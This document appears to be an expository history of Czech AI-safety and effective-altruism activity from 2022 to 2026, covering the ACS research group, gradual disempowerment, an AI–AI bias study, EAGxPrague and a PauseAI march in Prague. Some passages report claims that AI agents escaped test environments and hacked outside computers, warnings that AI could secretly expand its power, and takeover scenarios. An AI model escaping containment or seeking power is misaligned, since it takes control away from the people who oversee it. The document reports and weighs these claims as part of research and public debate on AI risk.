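Kulveit and Gavenčiak launched ACS in mid-2022 at Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute. Both came from the association, and Gavenčiak had just received the grant for that year's summer school. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Kulveit has a doctorate in physics from Charles University and had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018 the association had wanted to explore founding a research institution with a university, and ACS came close to that plan.

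The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) chose to work within the university alongside a partner nonprofit. The university offered colleagues in fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical physics, academic criticism, and the chance to supervise master's and doctoral students. The nonprofit could pay competitive salaries and act more flexibly. ACS was fully funded at launch, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers.

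Much alignment research is about a single relationship, between an AI system and the people who build it. Kulveit and Gavenčiak thought this relationship would interact strongly with others, such as those between companies and governments. For example, an AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics even if it did exactly what its developer wanted.

One of ACS's first topics was hierarchical agency, the relationship between a whole and its parts when both act like agents, as with a company and its employees. Game theory has good mathematics for players on the same level, but much less for relationships between levels, such as a cult that becomes more capable of acting as its members become less so. ACS wanted a "vertical game theory" to cover such cases.

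Another topic was people's conflicting wishes. Alignment proposals often assume that a person's wishes are consistent, but most people's are not. An AI trying to satisfy such a person might find it easier to push them into wanting consistent things, which could be dangerous.

A commenter on the launch announcement objected that the relationship between developers and their AI is vastly harder and more lethal than all the others. On this view, politics hardly matters until someone knows how to build an AGI that doesn't destroy the world. The objection is strong if a single AI could suddenly take over, but weaker if many systems spread through society over years, the case ACS mainly wanted to study.

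### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas of Telic Research and several colleagues developed that case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. The Decoder summarises the argument in *Study warns*.

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if it cares little about them. If AI systems do the work instead, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases may also count for less. Losses of influence in one area would then spread to others, since economic power affects politics and culture. People might be comfortable for a while but have no way to regain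 control if things went wrong.

It is hard to see why people would let this happen if their AI systems were aligned, since voters, business owners and governments could ask the systems to warn them and help them change course. If the systems weren't aligned, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that people can't control, and people would need to solve that problem first.

The best reply is that competition can push people into a result none of them wants. A company that keeps expensive human staff may lose its customers to one that doesn't, even if both owners have obedient AI and can see where the trend leads. Each AI would do what its owner asked, but people in general would still lose influence.

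This reply makes the early steps of the argument convincing. The claim that the loss would be permanent needs more support, because governments have often limited harmful competition and people would have years to act while they still held power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest ways to act, including regulation, taxes, ways to measure human influence, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. Their argument is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the risk is.

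### Do language models prefer their own kind of writing?

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model choosing between two items would favour the one that a language model had described. Such a bias is one way in which people might lose out as AI makes more decisions. Three of the six authors, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm and Kulveit, were ACS researchers.

They gathered human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, and had language models write an alternative to each. They then gave a model both versions and had it choose which product, paper or film to recommend. They presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, because some models tend to choose whatever comes first. GPT-4, for example, picked the first film summary 73 per cent of the time.

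A preference for AI text might mean only that the AI text was better, so Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what. The results for text by two OpenAI models were as follows.

| Writer and item | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4, papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4, films | 70% | 58% |
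| GPT-3.5, products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5, films | 56% | 57% |

The human comparison, which Laurito and colleagues call preliminary, is the weakest part of the experiment. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item. Six people could easily have unusual tastes in films, so the smaller gaps mean little. The gap of 53 percentage points for products described by GPT-4 is much harder to explain that way.

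Even a real gap doesn't prove that the models treated people unfairly, since a model might give weight to clear product information that human readers find dull. The experiment also used a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so someone would need to repeat it to find out whether current models behave the same way.

If they do, people who can't or won't pay for AI help with their writing could lose sales, jobs or academic recognition. Laurito and colleagues compare the cost of that help to a "gate tax". They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI agents trading mostly with one another could gradually push people out of parts of the economy.

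### ACS by 2026

ACS remained small. An undated list in Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* names six researchers: Kulveit (coordinator), Gavenčiak, Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík. In October 2025 ACS advertised several full-time posts on the EA Forum. It wanted people to study gradual disempowerment, investigate how language models see themselves and influence one another, and turn ideas about AI psychology into machine-learning experiments. ACS also said it generally withheld ideas that would mainly make AI more capable.

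The posts were for one or two years and paid between $80,000 and $300,000. The lowest salary was more than five times the $15,000 a year that Kulveit had once quoted for a mathematician in Prague. The people ACS hired could work in London or the San Francisco Bay Area instead of Prague.

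## The community and public campaigning, 2023 to 2026

While ACS hired researchers and Epistea managed grants, the association and the Prague effective altruists kept running retreats and meetups, where AI now took up much of the programme. From 2024 a few students also tried to interest the public in AI risk, and in 2026 they led a march through Prague. Some of the campaigners came from effective altruism, but they did not campaign in the association's name.

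### A reading group on extinction

By November 2025, Effective Altruism Prague had listed 53 past events on Meetup.com. At the 2017 rate of slightly more than one event a month, 53 events would cover about four years, so the list probably omits much of what the community has held since 2016. Both events on the group's calendar that month were about AI, although it told newcomers to expect discussions of careers, research, rationality and effective charities and did not mention AI.

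They were sessions of a reading group on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI will develop its own goals, that these will conflict with human goals, and that humans would easily lose the conflict. They conclude that people must prevent anyone from building superhuman AI for now.

The organisers divided the book into three 90-minute evenings. The first, on 21 October, covered the book's argument, and the second covered its story of how extinction might happen. Readers were to compare this story with others, such as *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which AI exterminates humanity and another that resembles an AI dictatorship. This was a good idea because a single detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, and a second story helps readers see which steps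 could have gone differently. The last evening was about how to stop the technology.

Shortly before the second session, three people had signed up for it online and one had signed up for the third. Registration was optional, so more may have come. The third session was in a tearoom, like the 2014 LessWrong meetup.

In 2017, the organisers had planned to introduce newcomers to charity evaluation first and AI risk later. The reading group reversed this approach, and Effective Altruism Prague welcomed people "completely new to the topic" to an evening discussion about human extinction. ChatGPT and its competitors had since made AI familiar, which probably made the subject easier to introduce. But few people signed up, which suggests that it was still hard to get people to come and discuss a book about it.

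### EAGxPrague 2025

The EAGx conference returned to Prague from 9 to 11 May 2025, at the Czech Technical University's Faculty of Nuclear Sciences and Physical Engineering. The organisers planned to select 300 people, compared with the 500 or more they had planned for in 2022. They aimed mainly at Central and Eastern Europe and welcomed people who had never attended an EA event.

Effective Altruism's *EAGxPrague 2025* lists 17 talks and panels announced before the conference. Six of them, or 35 per cent, were about AI, covering either its safety and governance or how it might help authoritarian rulers. Three were about animal welfare, two about global health and development, and one about biological and chemical weapons. The rest covered topics such as fundraising, forecasting and how to reduce suffering without exhausting oneself. AI was the largest cause on the list. The full programme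 ran in five parallel tracks for two days and included many more workshops and meetups, so AI's share of the full programme could be higher or lower.

On Friday evening the organisers also showed a musical about AI safety, *Out Of This Box*.

Several of the AI speakers came from the research circle around ACS. Raymond Douglas spoke on the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he wrote with Kulveit and others. Janků, the founder of Effective Thesis, moderated a discussion between Kulveit and the researcher Stanislav Fort on how to think about AI.

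Fort also gave a talk called "Adversarial attacks are a baby version of A(G)I alignment". Such an attack might alter a few pixels of a photograph so that a model makes a mistake no person would make. The comparison makes sense because in both cases a system that seems to share human judgement departs from it under pressure. The talk combined the two subjects that the Czech organisers had hoped to bring together at their cancelled 2017 workshop.

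Attendance was free, with a suggested donation of £70. If all 300 people had paid it, the organisers would have collected £21,000, less than a fifth of the total cost even at $500 per person ($150,000). The Centre for Effective Altruism funds EAGx events, so the Czech community still relied on foreign money for its largest gatherings.

One of the workshops was about AI and nuclear risk. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague* (2025), around 50 people took part, from fields including technology, policy and academia. Karim Kamel and Kseniia Pirnavskaia led them through forecasting exercises on how AI might change nuclear policy and strategy, and asked how they felt about the subject in general. The group also discussed possible benefits, such as better early-warning systems.

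Forecasting is difficult to apply to nuclear war, which is so rare that a forecaster could be badly wrong for decades without anyone finding out. It would be more useful to forecast smaller events that could happen soon, such as whether two nuclear powers will sign, by a given date, an agreement to keep humans in charge of launch decisions. Open Nuclear Network published no forecasts with its account of the workshop, so the event is better evidence of interest in the subject than of what the participants believed about it.

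### The summer programme at Hostačov

The association holds its longer gatherings at a chateau in Hostačov, a village east of Prague. Its 2026 summer programme, with applications due by 26 July, offered a residential retreat or single weekends. People could work on their own projects, study, and discuss the consequences of accelerating change.

The opportunities board on the Effective Altruism website listed the programme under "Building effective altruism" and "AI safety & policy", but not under giving or animal welfare. The listed benefits included meeting others interested in AI governance and learning about important causes in general. An AI system wrote the description, so its wording is poor evidence of what people did in the programme. The headings are somewhat better evidence of whom the association hoped to attract.

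AI had clearly become the cause that organisers presented to newcomers most often, and the reading group, the conference and the summer programme all reflect this. Counting these events would give a misleading picture of the association's priorities, however, because a conference takes far more resources than a reading group. EAGxPrague also covered other causes, including shrimp welfare and alcohol taxes.

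### PauseAI comes to Prague

One talk at EAGxPrague was about how effective protest movements are, and some Czechs were already trying to start one. In 2024 a high-school student decided to found a Czech chapter of PauseAI, an international movement that wants governments to stop companies from developing the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI expects its national groups to organise events, talk to the media and lobby politicians. Volunteers run most of these groups, which can apply to the international organisation for small grants.

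In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI members da Rui and Fournes argue that people worried about extinction have badly neglected public campaigning, and that a social movement could make efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed. This is plausible, since a politician who privately agrees with an expert may still do nothing if no voter cares. But a very small demonstration may persuade politicians that they can safely ignore the issue.

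On 31 August 2026 the Czech group held a march called Monday for Future, a name that recalls the Fridays for Future climate strikes. The organisers promised on the EA Forum that it would be the largest AI safety march in Central Europe to date. They announced speeches by several members of parliament and said the police had been supportive and had let them take their preferred route, from Jan Palach Square to Prague Castle.

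The organisers hoped for at least 500 people. *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*, Sedlák's article for the technology news site Lupa.cz on two new Czech nonprofits concerned with AI risk, estimated the turnout at a few dozen at most. After about an hour of speeches, the marchers set off towards the Office of the Government. Supporters from Brno were stuck on a train for 110 minutes.

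Sedlák thought the speakers were so badly prepared that some listeners left in annoyance, and he gave the march almost no chance of achieving its goals. He also suggested that turnout was low because Czechs worry more about the cost of housing and seldom protest over digital technology. Exceptions include the protests against Český Telecom's monopoly and, after 2010, against the anti-piracy treaty ACTA.

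The hope of 500 was unrealistic in any case. That February, PauseAI (2026) reported that more than 300 people had marched past the London offices of leading AI companies, and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The Prague organisers hoped to beat that in a city of about 1.4 million people, compared with about 9 million in London. Relative to population, 500 marchers in Prague would equal more than 3,000 in London. The turnout of 30 was less dismal than it looked, since it would equal about 190 in London and the group's first event had drawn only eight people.

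The campaign's known ties to effective altruism are personal. The student who started the chapter names Hostačov as a favourite EA event, and the organisers sought marchers on the EA Forum and asked readers to spread the word outside the movement too. They presented the march as PauseAI's own. It is not evidence that the association supports a pause, or that people who attend its retreats do.

### What a pause would require

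Sedlák's headline summarised the campaigners' demands as limits on new algorithms and chip production, and regulation of computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so governments could track them.

A limit on computing power weakens over time because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer chips. Suppose governments ban training a model on more than 1,000 chips, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a developer who obeys the rule can do what would have taken 8,000 chips at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the algorithms too. Restricting algorithms is much harder, since an algorithm is an idea that one researcher can explain to another. Enforcing such a rule would mean controlling what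 scientists publish and perhaps what they study.

The Czech government could do little of this alone, because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. Its best route would be through the European Union, which has some influence over the most advanced chips because the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce them.

People who take the danger equally seriously disagree about how long a pause should last. *AI 2040*, a post in a Czech newsletter on AI, discusses a scenario of the same name by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In their preferred plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop training more capable models, and most other countries join them. From 2030 to 2035, they let AI improve slowly until it matches the most brilliant humans. They then pause for several years, use these systems to work out how to make a superintelligence that cares about people,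 and build it in 2040.

The newsletter's author would prefer a longer stop to AI development, starting before AI reaches the level of human genius. Developers can't reliably predict how much more capable a round of training will make a model, so they might go past the safe level by accident. A model that people can control in ordinary use may also become uncontrollable when someone connects it to different tools. The author also thinks it naive to expect people to work out what is good within a few years, even with help from clever machines, given that great philosophers of the past defended slavery.

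These are good reasons to fear the last steps before superintelligence, but a longer pause gives the agreement more time to collapse. If the risk of collapse were 5 per cent each year, the agreement would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real risk might fall as countries got used to the rules or rise as cheating became easier. The choice between the plans depends on whether the world is more likely to lose control of an AI during the permitted training or to break an agreement that has to last for decades.

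### The case against a pause

Other critics reject a pause altogether. Novinky.cz's *Čeká svět AI apokalypsa?* (2026) reports that some experts consider the catastrophic scenarios exaggerated. If they are right, a pause would delay useful medicines and cheaper services to prevent something that would not have happened anyway. Donald Trump opposes a pause on the grounds that it would make American companies less competitive. That concern applies mostly to a country that pauses alone, and is weaker if a treaty also binds its rivals and inspectors can check that they comply.

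Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, regards much of the talk about AI safety as marketing and a smokescreen, according to *Máme se připravovat na AI apokalypsu?* (Ferčíková Konečná, 2026). In this view, American companies talk about risk to distract from their own failures and call for regulation to hold back competitors.

Regulation can protect big companies, which can afford more lawyers than small ones. But Mensch runs one of the competitors and has a financial interest of his own. The argument also doesn't fit PauseAI very well, since its members want the biggest companies to stop too.

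Ferčíková Konečná replies that the companies' sincerity matters less than what their systems have done. The commentary describes a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. This is the right answer to Mensch, because a warning can be self-serving and still be true. Ferčíková Konečná is less convincing on attacks against infrastructure, the disaster the commentary treats as most likely. The commentary's main example is a December 2025 cyberattack on more than thirty Polish wind and solar plants and a large heating plant. The attack shows that such systems are vulnerable, but it is little evidence of whether an AI would attack them of its own accord.

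A third group of critics thinks that both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to a debate dominated by visions of salvation and extinction. They want more attention to who is responsible for the systems people build and use. A pause on future models would not help someone already denied a loan because of a faulty program. However, courts could not hold a company accountable after an accident severe enough to destroy the courts themselves.

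### AI safety at the Czech Technical University

Some Czech researchers came to AI safety from concerns closer to those of Müller and Spielkamp. FEE CTU's *Responsible AI in Prague* describes a community of researchers, students and enthusiasts. Its core team, based in the university's computer science department, consists of assistant professor Gustav Šír and doctoral candidates Martin Krutský, Jiří Němeček and Jakub Peleška. Their research includes explainable AI, which is meant to make a system's decisions understandable, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.

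Responsible AI in Prague holds discussions on ethics, safety and regulation, and wants Czech AI researchers to pay more attention to how their work affects society. Its members admit that many of these subjects are outside their technical expertise, and they seek advice from philosophers and ethicists.

ACS also brings other disciplines into AI research, but it studies how humanity could lose control of its future, while Responsible AI in Prague wants fairness and safety to be part of ordinary AI development. Their methods can still overlap. For example, tools similar to those that explain why a program refused a loan may help engineers find out why a more powerful system disobeyed an instruction. EAGxPrague 2025 took place at another faculty of the same university as Responsible AI in Prague, but that does not make the group part of effective altruism.

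### Politicians and the public

The march's organisers claimed support in parliament, which is the clearest sign of contact between Czech campaigners and national politicians. But an announced speech is a small commitment, and it is unclear what the members of parliament were willing to support. A member might well speak about the dangers of AI without wanting to limit chip production. A photo caption in Ferčíková Konečná's commentary, published five weeks after the march, describes Czech politicians as mostly inattentive to the threat.

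Some prominent Czechs also warned about AI. In a video for the opening of the Forum 2000 conference that autumn, President Petr Pavel said that AI could bring enormous benefits but also strengthen manipulation and surveillance, and create risks that people don't yet know how to control (Novinky.cz, *AI přináší rizika, která ještě neumíme kontrolovat, varoval prezident Pavel*, 2026). In June, Věra Jourová, a former vice-president of the European Commission, had argued in *Čekáme na AI Černobyl, ale nemusíme* ("We are waiting for an AI Chernobyl, but we don't have to", 2026) that caution about AI was not unique to Europeans.

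Also in June, *AI jako hrozba* (AI as a Threat), a Czech think-tank paper (Sal, 2026), warned that advanced systems could pursue their own goals, secretly expand their power and endanger human society. The Prague reading group had discussed a similar argument. The paper also suggested that falling birth rates in developed countries might be a symptom of an AI revolution. This is hard to believe, since birth rates in many of those countries began to fall decades before chatbots were widely used.

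The march could not have prompted the June warnings, because it took place more than two months after them. There is also no sign that the campaigners influenced Pavel, who had many other reasons to talk about AI that autumn. Pollsters had also begun to treat AI as a public issue before the march. CVVM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports on the first set of AI questions in the polling centre's regular survey. The questions, asked in late March and early April, included how worried or enthusiastic people were about AI's development.
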